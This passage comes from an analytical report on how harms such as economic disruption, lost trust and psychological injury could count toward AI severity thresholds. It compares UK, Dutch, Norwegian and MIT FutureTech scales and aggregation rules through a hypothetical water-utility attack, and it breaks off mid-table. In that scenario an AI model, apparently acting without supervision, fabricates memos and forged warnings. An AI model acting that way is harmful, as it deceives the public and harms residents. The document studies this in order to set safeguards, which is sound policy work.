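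The centre also assumed that output would rise in a straight line from October 8 to full production in early January 2026, and that JLR would then run at 120% of its previous capacity for three months. The extra output would make up about two and a half weeks of normal production, although the centre didn't think this would significantly affect the total loss. The modelled loss ranged from £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and a slower recovery could have pushed it higher.

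The £1.9 billion total covers only UK operations, although JLR's factories stopped worldwide, and the centre's method excludes effects on individuals. A supplier that keeps paying idle staff records their wages as a loss. If it lays them off instead, its loss shrinks, but the workers lose income that the total doesn't count. The centre acknowledged the layoffs and pay cuts in its statement, but treated them as a human impact separate from the total.

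Ilia Kolochenko, the head of a security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that the estimate might be a small fraction of the eventual loss, because rivals could exploit stolen trade secrets. He may be right, but the centre had no sound way to measure such a loss by October. *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* (Leiserson, 2025) praises the centre's speed and openness, and notes that it would have to check its first assessments against later data.

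The centre's scale also considers how many organisations an event affects, so that a large loss at one company isn't treated as a national disaster. An event reaches Category 3 of 5 if it costs between £1 billion and £5 billion and materially affects more than 2,700 UK organisations. The JLR attack affected over 5,000. A payment outage that costs millions of people a few pounds each might not meet the organisation threshold, because the centre counts an organisation only if it loses at least £1,000.

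### The water utility and a $1 billion test

The hypothetical attack on the water utility causes $300 million of property damage and $2.5 billion of lost trade. Some of that trade is lost to interruption, because restaurants can't open without water, and some to avoidance, because customers stay away from restaurants that do open. Losses on this scale are plausible. Rose's *Estimating the Total Economic Impacts of Terrorist Attacks* describes a model in which a two-week disruption to the Los Angeles water system caused more than $20 billion of business interruption before accounting for adaptation.

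Some of the $2.5 billion in sales is only delayed or moved to other places. If residents postpone 20% of the purchases, such as furniture that they buy a month later, and make another 40% in shops elsewhere in the country, the national loss falls by $1.5 billion to $1.0 billion. If businesses would have spent half of the remaining revenue on supplies, and the suppliers find other buyers, the lost income is $0.5 billion.

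| What is added to the $0.3 billion of property damage | Total | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.3 billion | No |
| All lost trade | $2.8 billion | Yes |
| Lost trade, less postponed purchases | $2.3 billion | Yes |
| Lost trade, less postponed and moved purchases | $1.3 billion | Yes |
| Lost income only, after the same allowances | $0.8 billion | No |

Postponed and moved purchases alone would have to make up at least 72% of the lost trade to bring the total down to $1 billion. So switching from sales to income determines the result here, although the attack is the same in every row. A regional government would reach a different answer, because purchases that moved to another region are a loss to its businesses.

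Avoidance could also spread beyond the utility's customers. Rose and Blomberg point out that when terrorists contaminate one city's water, neighbouring utilities may shut down until they have tested their own, and households there may stop using the tap. Rose's *Behavioral economic consequences of disasters* describes fear as intentional in terrorist attacks and accidental in toxic spills. Forged warnings cause fear intentionally, as terrorist attacks do, so the case for counting the illness they cause also applies to the trade they drive away.

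A legislature could settle most of these questions by briefly defining economic disruption as income lost within the country during the first year, minus purchases that people postponed or made elsewhere, plus emergency response costs. The one-year limit would miss slow effects like those in the Los Angeles simulation, but those are the hardest to separate from a recession or a city's ordinary decline. Developers would still have to guess at the adjustments before an attack, so if their forecast is close to $1 billion, they should state the adjustments and show the result with and without them.

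## Measuring lost trust in institutions

Unlike lost trade, lost trust has no natural unit, so researchers mostly measure trust by asking people about it. In 2025 the OECD asked people in 33 member countries and five candidate countries how much they trusted their national government, from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). The OECD counted answers of 6 to 10 as high or moderately high trust, 5 as neutral, and 0 to 4 as low or no trust. On average, 40% of people in member countries reported high or moderately high trust and 43% reported low or no trust, according to the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026). The Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* reports that 27% of Americans said they trusted the federal government when asked the same question in 2026.

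In the OECD's definition, trusting a person or an institution means believing that they will live up to an "expectation of positive behaviour". People can therefore lose trust because an institution got worse or because they came to believe something false about it, and the survey score is the same in both cases.

### What a ten-point fall means

In the water utility case, trust in the utility falls by 10 points. If trust here means the share of residents who answer 6 or higher, very different changes of opinion could produce that drop.

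| Change among 100 residents | Share answering 6 or more | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people move from 6 to 5 | Falls by 10 points | Falls by 0.1 |
| 10 people move from 9 to 0 | Falls by 10 points | Falls by 0.9 |
| 30 people move from 10 to 6 | No change | Falls by 1.2 |

The last row has the largest drop in average trust, but the headline figure does not show it at all. The headline figure can also hide which residents lost trust. If the forged warnings reached only a fifth of residents, a 10-point fall overall could be a 50-point fall among that fifth.

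The measured share can also change by chance. With 1,000 randomly chosen residents in each of two surveys, it could move by about 4 points even if nobody changed their mind. With 100 in each, it could move by about 14. A national survey might well reach only 100 of the utility's customers, so it couldn't reliably detect a 10-point fall. The utility would need its own surveys, including one from before the attack.

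Researchers can also track behaviour, such as how many households boil their water after an official notice, how many people turn up for a vaccine, or how many still use a government website. Behaviour is harder to fake than an opinion, but it can also be misleading. People who no longer trust the utility may boil all their tap water, so compliance with a boil-water notice could rise as trust falls. Others may fail to comply only because they never saw the notice.

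### The Dutch scoring system

The Dutch government's national risk assessment scores damage to institutions, among other harms. ANV, a network of Dutch research institutes and intelligence services, wrote the scoring guide, *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022). The guide has 18 criteria, from deaths to environmental damage, and analysts rate each scenario from A (limited) to E (catastrophic) on every criterion that applies.

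RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, translates one criterion as "violation of the democratic constitutional system". The criterion has five indicators, and for each one analysts decide whether the damage is absent, limited or considerable.

| Indicator | An example of considerable damage |
|---|---|
| Political representation | People stop voting en masse and look for other routes |
| Public administration | Large parts of the population form their own alternative government |
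| Public order and security | The state loses its monopoly on force in several places |
| Independent courts | Large groups set up their own justice and carry it out |
| Constitutional rights and freedoms | Extremists or criminals make rights impossible to exercise across a substantial area |

Limited damage to one or two indicators puts a scenario in class A, and considerable damage to one or two puts it in class C. Class E requires either considerable damage to four indicators or damage to all five that is considerable for at least three. If the damage is limited on every relevant indicator but lasts more than six months, the score goes up by one class.

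ANV mentions lost trust under the first four indicators, but only as one possible cause of damage, alongside bribery, intimidation and disinformation. It defines damage as a structural hindrance to how the institution functions. If half the country said in a survey that it distrusts the courts, that would not add to the score as long as the courts kept working normally. However, ANV also counts "undermining", where the effect may not show until later.

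A separate criterion covers the wider social climate, and analysts choose the class from descriptions of emotions, behaviour and social consequences. These are the kinds of behaviour it lists:

| Class | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| A | Negative media coverage and unrest on social media |
| B | Brief violence or looting, mass hoarding, and groups that stop using digital banking or government systems |
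| C | People taking the law into their own hands, widespread avoidance, and groups withdrawing from society |
| D | Intimidation and political or group-based killings |
| E | Large-scale intimidation and a series of attacks or killings |

If people are angry but do nothing about it, analysts use the behaviour column to set the class. They are also supposed to give class A, or no score, to unrest that passes without significantly affecting the stability of society. ANV's table makes this rule less clear, because it lists "temporary social unrest" as a consequence in class B.

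The attack on the water utility would score low on both criteria. A water company is hardly one of the institutions on the first list. If residents also began to doubt the government's emergency orders, analysts might record limited damage to public administration, which is class A, or B if it lasted more than six months. Mass hoarding of bottled water is class B on the second criterion, but the score would drop to A or nothing if shelves and habits returned to normal within a month. The Dutch method gives almost no weight to the 10 points themselves.

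### Norway predicts mistrust from the event

*Risk Analysis at a Societal Level* (2019), the method of Norway's civil protection directorate (DSB), predicts public reactions from features of the event. Analysts rate seven features from 0 to 5 and average the three highest ratings. One feature, "breach of expectations", is how strongly people believe, "rightly or wrongly", that the authorities could have prevented the event or prepared for it better. DSB assumes that the stronger this belief, the more people will mistrust the authorities.

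Suppose analysts rate the water utility attack 5 for being unfamiliar, 4 for breaching expectations, 4 for striking at random, and no more than 3 for any other feature. The three highest ratings average 4.3, which puts the attack in class D, the second highest. Analysts also rate whether the event was a deliberate act, which DSB defines as one planned and carried out by a person, a group or a state. An AI model acting without supervision doesn't fit that definition. If analysts decided that it did and rated this feature 5, the average would rise to 4.7 and the attack would move to class E.

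Unlike a survey, this method works before an event happens, which is when a developer has to judge a model. But the score is a guess about mistrust based on theory, and it would be the same even if trust in the authorities rose after the event.

DSB scores damage to democratic institutions separately. Analysts rate four features from 0 to 3: threats to elected bodies, threats to key institutions (the central administration, courts, financial sector and media), violation of society's key values, and violation of personal security. An average below 1 scores nothing, and 2.6 or more is class E. With ratings of 0, 1, 1 and 2, the water utility attack would average exactly 1 and reach class A. So an attack can rank near the top for public reaction but at the bottom for damage to democratic institutions. Sweden has also assessed how scenarios would affect democracy and the rule of law, among other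 national values, according to the Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency's *A summary of risk areas and scenario analyses 2012-2015*.

### How long a loss of trust lasts

Greece is the clearest case of trust that fell and stayed low. The OECD tracks the share of Greeks who "tend to trust" their government using Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. That share fell from above 50% in 2004 to 7% in 2012, during a depression that shrank the country's GDP by a quarter. Trust then recovered unevenly, but even its peaks in 2015 and 2020 did not exceed 37%, compared with an average of 44% before 2008.

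The depression can't explain all of this, because trust began to fall after 2004, about five years before the depression started. The later economic recovery didn't restore trust either. Unemployment fell from 16% in 2020 to 8.5% in 2025, but the OECD's survey recorded another drop in trust between 2023 and 2025. The OECD suggests that perceptions may lag behind improvements. Still, a decade of hardship is a poor guide to how one cyberattack would affect trust.

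Elsewhere, trust has recovered quickly. In the 18 countries with comparable data for all three of the OECD's surveys, the share of people with high or moderately high trust fell from 43.2% in 2021 to 40.8% in 2023, a period of high inflation after the pandemic. By 2025 it had regained about four-fifths of that loss, reaching 42.7%. Trust fell much further in Iceland and South Korea, but ended above its 2021 level in both. The 2021 baseline may distort these changes, since the pandemic seems to have raised trust in many countries in 2020 and 2021.

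Trust can also change a lot for reasons that have little to do with a disaster. It rose by 22 points in Japan between 2021 and 2025, and by 12 points in Brazil between early 2022 and 2025. A 10-point fall in trust in a national government is therefore within the normal range of political change, and a threshold that counted every such fall would often count ordinary shifts in public opinion.

A sensible minimum would be a fall in trust that clearly exceeds the change in comparable places over the same period and lasts at least two years. The fall in Greece lasted long enough, though trust was already sliding before the depression, which would complicate the comparison. The dip in the 18 countries would not meet the minimum. The water utility attack couldn't meet it yet, because a single reading soon after the event can't show how long a fall lasts. Under laws like California's, which usually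 give a developer 15 days to report an incident, trust could therefore be part of a later review but not of that report.

### Trust as a harm or as a cause of harm

One way to handle lost trust is to ignore survey scores and count only the harms that lost trust causes, such as illness among people who refuse a vaccine or deaths among people who ignore a true warning. These harms already have units, but they may come years later, when many other causes are involved, and some will never be traced to the event.

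The argument for counting trust directly is that its benefits are too scattered to list. The OECD argues that trusted governments can pass reforms and win support for their policies without relying so heavily on enforcement. When a government loses trust, the harms are many and small, such as slower tax returns and longer arguments, and no analyst will add them all up. Some people would also say that living among institutions nobody believes is bad in itself, whatever the consequences. That seems right, but it doesn't tell us how much weight to give lost trust, and nobody has a good way to convert points of trust into deaths.

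Counting both lost trust and the harms that result from it can lead to double counting. Suppose that, after the forged warnings, 50,000 more customers would ignore a genuine notice to boil their water. If there is a 10% chance of contamination in the next five years, and 2% of those who ignore the notice would fall seriously ill, the expected harm is 100 serious illnesses. An analyst who adds these illnesses to the total, then adds a penalty for lost trust because it leaves people exposed to bad water, counts the same illnesses twice.

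ANV has explicit rules against double counting. It counts mental illness caused by a damaged social climate under injuries and the cost of vandalism under costs, and it excludes harm to democratic institutions from the social climate score. DSB's Norwegian method is looser. It includes income that businesses lose through damaged reputation in financial losses and also scores public mistrust, so both scores could rise if customers abandoned a bank after a botched response.

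For a threshold expressed in deaths and dollars, counting the results of lost trust is better than measuring the loss of trust itself. A separate entry for trust makes sense only for harms the other entries leave out, and analysts would have to specify those harms.

### Distrust that an institution has earned

A more basic objection to counting lost trust as a harm is that some institutions deserve to lose it, such as a utility that neglected its defences. The OECD considers this response healthy because institutions have a reason to improve when trust depends on their performance. ANV similarly asks whether riots after a police shooting are damage or the start of an improvement. A threshold that counted every fall in trust as a harm would treat exposing a cover-up as harming the public and give officials an excuse to hide failures.

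A fall in trust caused by forged evidence is different. If a model fabricates memos in which the utility's managers agree to hide contamination, residents who believe them learn nothing true, and an honest, well-run utility would suffer as much as a negligent one. The loss gives nobody a reason to improve, except perhaps at detecting forgeries.

The water utility attack causes both accurate and mistaken distrust. Customers have learned that someone could break into the system. Some may also wrongly believe that the utility itself sent the false evacuation orders. Even those who know the orders were forged have reason to doubt the next message, because they now know that anyone might have sent it. Their distrust is accurate, but the forger created the conditions for it.

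A survey could partly separate these groups by adding a factual question to the usual one. If 4 of the 10 points came from people who wrongly believed that the utility had issued the orders, the case for counting those 4 would be the strongest. The split would be rough, because people who already disliked the utility would be more likely to believe that it had issued them.

The objection is weaker when applied to the results of distrust. Illness caused by ignoring a genuine notice belongs in the total whether or not the distrust was justified, just as illness caused by unfounded fear does.

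### A yes-or-no test

The easiest way to include trust in a threshold would be to ask one question, adapted from the Dutch idea of structural damage: did a public institution become unable to perform one of its main functions for at least six months because people would no longer rely on it? A court whose rulings a large part of the public ignores would qualify, as would an emergency service whose evacuation orders no one follows anymore.

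Testing whether an event has left an institution unable to perform its main functions requires no survey from before the event and no way to convert lost trust into an equivalent number of lives. A scare campaign couldn't easily meet this test, and neither could a scandal that leaves an institution unpopular but working. The test would also be fairly simple to write into a law, although the law would need to define "unable" and "main functions".

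This test would miss a number of serious cases. The 10-point fall at the water utility would not meet it, because customers who distrust a water company mostly keep using its water. Slow erosion of trust would not meet it until something broke. An alert system that nobody believes appears to work until the next flood, so the loss of trust could go uncounted for years, until after people had died. Even Greece in 2012, with trust in government at 7%, might not have met the test, because the state kept holding elections and collecting taxes.

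## Combining different harms into one severity level

The invented attack on the water utility causes 22 deaths, 30 serious injuries, lasting distress for 9,000 people, $300 million of property damage, $2.5 billion of lost trade and a 10-point fall in trust. A company either releases a model or holds it back, so someone has to combine these measurements into a single answer, using a method called an aggregation rule.

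### Four aggregation rules

In the formulas below, h is the amount of one kind of harm, s is the severity level analysts give that harm (say, from 1 to 5), T is a threshold, w is a weight, and S is the combined result.

| Rule | Formula | Effect on secondary harm |
|---|---|---|
| Any single criterion | Severe if hᵢ ≥ Tᵢ for at least one kind of harm i | Matters only if it crosses a threshold of its own |
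| Highest category | S = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) | Matters only if it scores higher than every direct harm |
| Weighted sum | S = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ, severe if S ≥ T | All of it adds to the total, in proportion to its weight |
| Separate scores | (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ), with no total | Stays visible but triggers nothing by itself |

California's law applies the any-criterion rule to the amount of harm, so either enough deaths and serious injuries or enough property damage meets the threshold. The EU's test for a serious incident works the same way, since any one of its four results is sufficient. Under such a rule, lost trust could count through the OECD's extra category of harm to communities.

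This rule handles near misses badly. In California, an incident that kills exactly 50 people and destroys exactly $1 billion of property falls just short of both thresholds, while one that kills 51 people and damages no property meets the threshold for deaths.

Taking the highest category is the same rule with more levels, since an event scores at least 4 exactly when one of its harms does. It has the same problem with near misses, because an event with five harms at level 3 still scores only 3.

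A weighted sum solves that problem but requires a common unit for deaths, illness and money. Whoever sets the weights has to decide how many people with lasting distress equal one death, and a small change in that number can change the severity level.

Averaging scores can make a threat look less severe when analysts count more of its harms. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) scores each health threat from 1 to 5 on several measures and averages the scores. Suppose a disease scores 5 for deaths and 5 for days in critical care, for an average of 5. If analysts add a measure for psychological injury and the disease scores 2 on it, the average drops to 4, even though they have recorded more harm. This can't happen while the list of measures stays fixed, but it can happen when analysts add secondary harms to an existing list.

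### The MIT FutureTech scale

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm 24 kinds of AI risk might cause by 2030. They needed one severity scale for everything from discrimination to bioweapons, and adapted it from work by Simon Mylius and by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The research group MIT FutureTech has published the full scale, which has five levels and ten kinds of harm. The table summarises four of the ten.

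| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Harmful content | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Moderately offensive at most | Minor violations at most |
| 2 Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Misinformation affecting thousands | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Incitement to violence | Systematic voter suppression |
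| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Mass radicalisation | Breakdown of institutions |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | "global breakdown of truth and trust" | Global democratic collapse |

The other six are damage to infrastructure, damage to property, environmental damage, unequal treatment, human and civil rights, and privacy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to rate it at the highest level that any of those harms reached.

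Secondary harm fits this scale poorly. None of the ten columns covers psychological injury, although Saeri and colleagues say the scale's intangible harms include effects on wellbeing. The financial column covers direct loss, so it probably leaves out the income a restaurant loses when frightened customers stay away. The word "trust" appears only once, at the top level for harmful content, so an expert would have no obvious place to record a whole city's loss of trust in its emergency services.

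Experts may struggle to rate a harm that has no column on the severity scale. One of the survey's 24 risks was harm to AI systems themselves, which none of the columns covered. The researchers told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights, but they found this difficult, and several explained that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question rather than a view of the risk. Saeri and colleagues left the ratings for this risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to take the low scores as a sign that it was unimportant.

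They gave no such warning about psychological injury. An expert who expected an AI system to make thousands of people mentally ill could have treated this as physical harm or ignored it, and we can't tell which from the combined ratings.

### What the experts concluded

The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, experts divided 100 percentage points among the five levels twice, once assuming governments and companies carried on as usual and once assuming they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Between rounds, they saw the group's ratings and anonymous reasons and could change their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, and between 34 and 163 rated each risk.

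The experts estimated that, if nothing changed, 18 of the 24 risks would each have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. With practical efforts, five risks would stay above 10% and all 24 above 5%. Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks had the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. False information averaged 3.44, but the experts thought it less likely to be catastrophic (12.8%, against 21.5% for dangerous capabilities).

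The highest-category rule probably raised these probabilities, because a risk counted as catastrophic if it was catastrophic in any one of ten categories. If each kind of harm had an independent 1% chance of reaching level 5, the chance that at least one did would be 9.6%. Real harms tend to occur together, which makes the effect smaller. But a developer who added psychological injury, economic disruption and lost trust to such a scale would still classify more events as severe, even if the top level of each new category were hard to reach.

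The definition of catastrophe matters at least as much. Earlier forecasting tournaments used stricter definitions, in one case 800 million deaths, and put the probability by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records.

The experts' answers differed a little without the scale. When the researchers asked them to pick the three risks that worried them most, 22.1% chose disinformation and influence, and 21.6% chose the loss of a shared sense of reality. Both were among the five most common choices, though neither was among the five risks rated most severe. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the scale may not fully capture some of the experts' concerns. Another possible explanation is that everyone answered this question about all 24 risks, while only specialists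 rated the severity of each one.

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* calculates expected severity by multiplying each severity level by its probability and adding the results. A risk with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% for levels 1 to 5 scores 2.55. An even chance of level 1 or level 5 scores 3, and so does a certainty of level 3. In the physical harm column, this means a 50% chance of more than a million deaths gets the same score as a certainty of between 1 and 99 casualties. Such an average can roughly rank risks, but it is unsuitable for setting a severity threshold.

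### Implied prices of a life

Any scale that puts deaths and money on the same level implies an exchange rate between them. On the MIT FutureTech scale, 1 to 99 casualties are on the same level as losses of $1 million to $100 million. The scale doesn't define "casualties", but it presumably means deaths, because the level below covers severe injuries without deaths.

For any severity level that can be reached through either deaths or financial loss, dividing the minimum loss in dollars by the minimum number of deaths gives a rough price per life.

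| Scale or threshold | Lives | Money | Money per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT FutureTech, level 3 | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| MIT FutureTech, level 4 | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
| MIT FutureTech, level 5 | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| California's SB 53 | 50, including serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, lowest reading | 2,000 | $200 billion | $100 million |

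The highest price is a thousand times the lowest. The drafters almost certainly didn't think of these figures as prices, but the ratios affect how easily economic disruption can make an event count as severe. Under OpenAI's definition, only enormous economic losses rank with a few thousand deaths. At the top of the MIT FutureTech scale, a $100 billion financial crisis ranks with an epidemic that kills a million people. At FEMA's value of $12.5 million per life, those deaths alone would be valued at $12.5 trillion.

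Saeri and colleagues warn that levels may not match across kinds of harm, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. After testing the scale with six experts who reasoned aloud, they raised the minimum for catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. The change left a gap, so a $50 billion loss doesn't belong to any level. They think agreeing on a proper scale would take a separate expert study.

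### How the UK scores national risks

The UK government has compared unlike disasters for years, using a method that covers secondary harm much more fully. The method assesses seven dimensions: human welfare, behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2023 register, places mental health under casualties and public outrage under behaviour. An older method paper that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published has two behavioural indicators, public perception and public outrage. Analysts score each indicator from 0 to 5 according to the scope, scale and duration of the harm.

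The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* gives the ranges for three indicators. Level 1 covers smaller amounts of harm than the table shows.

| Level | Deaths | Casualties, including mental health | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions of pounds |
| 3 Moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 Significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
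| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

The price per life implied by these ranges rises with the size of the disaster, from about £2.4 million at the start of level 3 to £10 million at the start of level 5, whereas on the MIT FutureTech scale it falls. The UK ranges also allow about two casualties for every death at each level. If officials count every mental illness as a casualty, each one has about half the weight of a death, which is far more than it would have in disability-adjusted life years. The definition of a mental health casualty is therefore extremely important, but the register doesn't give one.

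The UK's National Risk Register doesn't give the formula for combining the dimensions. The 2025 edition explains only that officials combine the scores into a single impact score. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes overall impact as "driven by the most severe consequences across seven dimensions", which suggests something close to the highest-category rule.

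The register's scores for failure of the water supply support that reading. The impact score rose from 1 in 2025 to 5, the highest possible, in the 2026 register, because further analysis found much larger effects on essential services than officials had expected. If the score were a simple average of seven dimensions, raising one of them from 0 to 5 would add only 0.7, far less than the four-point rise. Officials may have rescored other dimensions too, but one dimension apparently carries a lot of weight.

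Much of this extra harm is direct under the definitions used here. A hospital without water struggles to treat patients whatever the public believes. But the guide also mentions that officials might consider evacuating an area after a long outage, and an evacuation causes secondary harm.

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on July 14, 2026, has a new entry for a cyberattack on water infrastructure. Some of the new cyber scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

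Two limits of the UK method matter for AI. According to the older method paper, analysts scored single events but not several risks occurring at once. If officials treated the hack and the forged warnings as two separate risks, neither score would show the harm they did together. Slow problems are also left out of the register and covered in a separate analysis of "chronic" risks, which include disinformation and the long-term effects of AI. A gradual loss of trust therefore doesn't get a score from 1 to 5, although officials must now consider how chronic risks worsen sudden ones.

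Even within one government, the same harm can be assigned different severity levels because assessments use different ranges. The 22 deaths in the water utility case would be level 2 in the national register but level 1 in the UK Health Security Agency's assessment, where level 1 covers up to 40 deaths. The agency reports small differences in overall impact between its assessment and the register for the same scenarios, because some of the measures differ.

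### The water utility under three rules

The table shows how the attack scores with and without its secondary harm. The weighted sum uses a threshold of $1 billion, FEMA's value of $12.5 million per death, and an assumed value of $1 million per serious injury.

| Rule | Direct harm only | All harm | Does the result change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single criterion, California's thresholds | Not severe: 42 casualties, $0.3 billion | Severe: 52 casualties | Yes |
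| Highest category, MIT FutureTech scale | Level 4, for property damage | Level 4 | No |
| Highest category, UK ranges | Level 3, for economic cost | Level 5, for mental health casualties | Yes |
| Weighted sum | $480 million, not severe | $605 million to $3.2 billion | Depends on the weights |

Secondary harm does not raise the attack's severity level on the MIT FutureTech scale. The $300 million of property damage already puts the attack at level 4. The ten road deaths leave physical harm at level 3. Even if the lost trade counted as direct financial loss, it would also be level 4, since level 5 starts at $100 billion. The scale has no column for the 9,000 people in distress or the fall in trust.

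Level 4 is also very wide. An attack that killed 900,000 people would get the same score as this one.

Under this rule, whether secondary harm affects the severity level depends on how bad the direct harm is. If the attack had caused only $50 million of property damage, its direct harm would be level 3, and $2.5 billion of lost trade could raise the overall level to 4. Both versions of the attack would then be level 4, but for different reasons.

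The same rule gives a very different result with the UK ranges. The property damage, about £220 million, is level 3. Lost trade raises the economic cost to level 4, and the 9,000 people with lasting distress are more than four times the number needed for level 5. So the types of harm a scale counts can matter more than the rule for combining them. This is only a partial score, because the published ranges don't cover public outrage or essential services.

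A weighted sum requires putting a dollar value on distress and deciding how much of the lost trade to count. Direct harm comes to $480 million, and the road deaths raise the total to $605 million. The severity level then depends on how much distress and lost trade add to that total.

| Price of one case of lasting distress | Share of lost trade counted | Total | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
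| $0 | 0% | $605 million | No |
| $10,000 | 0% | $695 million | No |
| $10,000 | 10% | $945 million | No |
| $50,000 | 0% | $1,055 million | Yes |
| $0 | 20% | $1,105 million | Yes |
| $10,000 | 100% | $3,195 million | Yes |

Each of these weights has some basis. The $10,000 price is close to the combined amount for treatment and lost productivity in FEMA's older software. An analyst would get $50,000 by valuing a year of healthy life at $250,000 and assuming the illness takes away a fifth of it. Counting 20% of lost trade matches the earlier estimate of $0.5 billion in lost income. If the total excludes lost trade, the attack crosses the threshold when distress is priced at about $44,000 per person.

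The dollar value assigned to lost trust could also determine the result. At $40 million per percentage point, the 10-point fall would raise the total from $605 million to just over $1 billion, but there is no basis for that value or any other.

The weights given to direct harms can make it irrelevant whether secondary harms count. California's two thresholds imply a value of $20 million for each death or serious injury. At that rate, the 42 direct casualties add up to $840 million, and property damage brings the total to $1.14 billion. The attack is then severe even without counting road deaths, frightened residents or lost sales. Under California's actual rule, the same direct harm meets neither threshold.

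### Overlap between kinds of harm

The rules also differ in how much double counting distorts the result. A ruined pump could appear on the MIT FutureTech scale as infrastructure damage, property damage and direct financial loss. Double counting hardly matters under the highest-category rule, because recording a $300 million loss twice at level 4 still gives level 4. In a weighted sum, recording the same loss under both property damage and financial loss turns $300 million into $600 million.

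Double counting is harder to spot when one harm is measured in people and the other in dollars. Suppose 2,000 of the 9,000 residents in distress can't work for a year, and each would have produced $50,000 of output, for a total loss of $100 million. If the dollar value assigned to each case of distress already includes lost productivity, as a figure taken from FEMA's software would, an analyst who also enters the $100 million as economic disruption counts that loss twice.

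An AI severity threshold could prevent some of this by counting harms in a fixed order, in the spirit of the Dutch rules against double counting. It would count deaths only as deaths and illness only as illness, exclude output lost to death or illness from the economic total, and put any entry for lost trust last.

The any-criterion rule is the least affected by overlap between categories, because it never adds different kinds of harm together. It still needs some separation between them, because if the economic total includes the cost of treating mental illness, the same illness can count toward two thresholds. However, crossing both has no more effect than crossing one.

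### One number or several

Government planners have good reasons to combine harms into one score. The 2026 guide covers 95 risks, and a single impact score lets an official compare a flood with a cyberattack on one chart. A combined score also makes it harder for a company to describe an event by whichever harm looks smallest. And a duty to hold back a model requires a yes-or-no trigger, which separate scores don't provide.

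But a single number hides judgments that few people would accept if they saw them written down. Saeri and colleagues ask how many deaths are equivalent to systematic voter suppression, and they don't claim to know. A merged score is also of little use in deciding how to respond to an event. If the water utility attack is level 5 because thousands of people are ill, the region needs clinicians, but if it is level 5 because equipment is wrecked, the region needs engineers.

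Scoring each kind of harm separately, and counting an event as severe if any one score crosses its own threshold, seems the best compromise for an AI severity threshold. Nobody would have to decide how many deaths are equivalent to a given loss of trust. Analysts would publish every score, so readers could see which harm had triggered the safeguards. Because each extra criterion makes more events count as severe, the thresholds for psychological injury and economic disruption would have to be high enough to exclude the ordinary disruption that follows any large accident.

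Near misses would remain a problem. A legislature could deal with them by dividing each harm by its threshold, adding the results, and treating a total of 1 or more as severe. The direct harm from the water utility attack would score 42/50 + 0.3/1, or 1.14. This is a weighted sum again, with the same implied price of $20 million per casualty, so it would be wise to include only deaths, serious physical injuries and property damage in the sum. Otherwise, moderate distress and a moderate fall in trade could together make an event severe when there was hardly any direct harm.

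## How much of the harm to attribute to an AI model

The scores for the water utility attack measure how bad the whole event was, not how much worse an AI model made it. A model may contribute almost nothing to an enormous disaster, for instance if it only repeats advice the attackers already had, or it may cause all the harm in a small one.

### Added harm

Added harm is the expected harm with an AI model minus the expected harm without it:

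Added harm = (p₁ × h₁) − (p₀ × h₀)

Here p is the chance of an event in a given period, h is the harm if it happens, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the model.

Suppose a utility has a 2% chance each year of an attack that leaves 6,000 people in lasting distress. A new AI model raises the chance to 5% and the number of people to 9,000. Expected cases of distress rise from 120 to 450 a year, so the model adds 330. More frequent attacks account for 180 of these and more harmful attacks for 150. The severity of an attack is still 9,000 cases, regardless of its probability.

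The two questions are easy to merge. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its capability thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation at the point where a model causes additional expected harm "at severe scale". That could mean either that the additional harm must itself be severe or that a small addition to a severe event is enough. If 1,000 cases of lasting distress counted as severe, the attack above would qualify only on the second reading.

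Analysts can avoid this ambiguity by using total harm to decide whether a scenario is severe, and added harm to decide whether a particular model needs safeguards against it. OpenAI's criteria come close to this by treating severity and novelty as separate requirements.

Subtracting the harm that would have happened without AI is harder when a model acts on its own. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) starts from the risk that exists without AI, but notes that scenarios in which people lose control of a model have no such baseline. On that view, all the harm from the water utility attack is added harm, because without AI no model could have gone wrong. An analyst who instead compares the model with human hackers, who also attack utilities, will get a smaller number.

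### Choosing the comparison

| Comparison | What the difference measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
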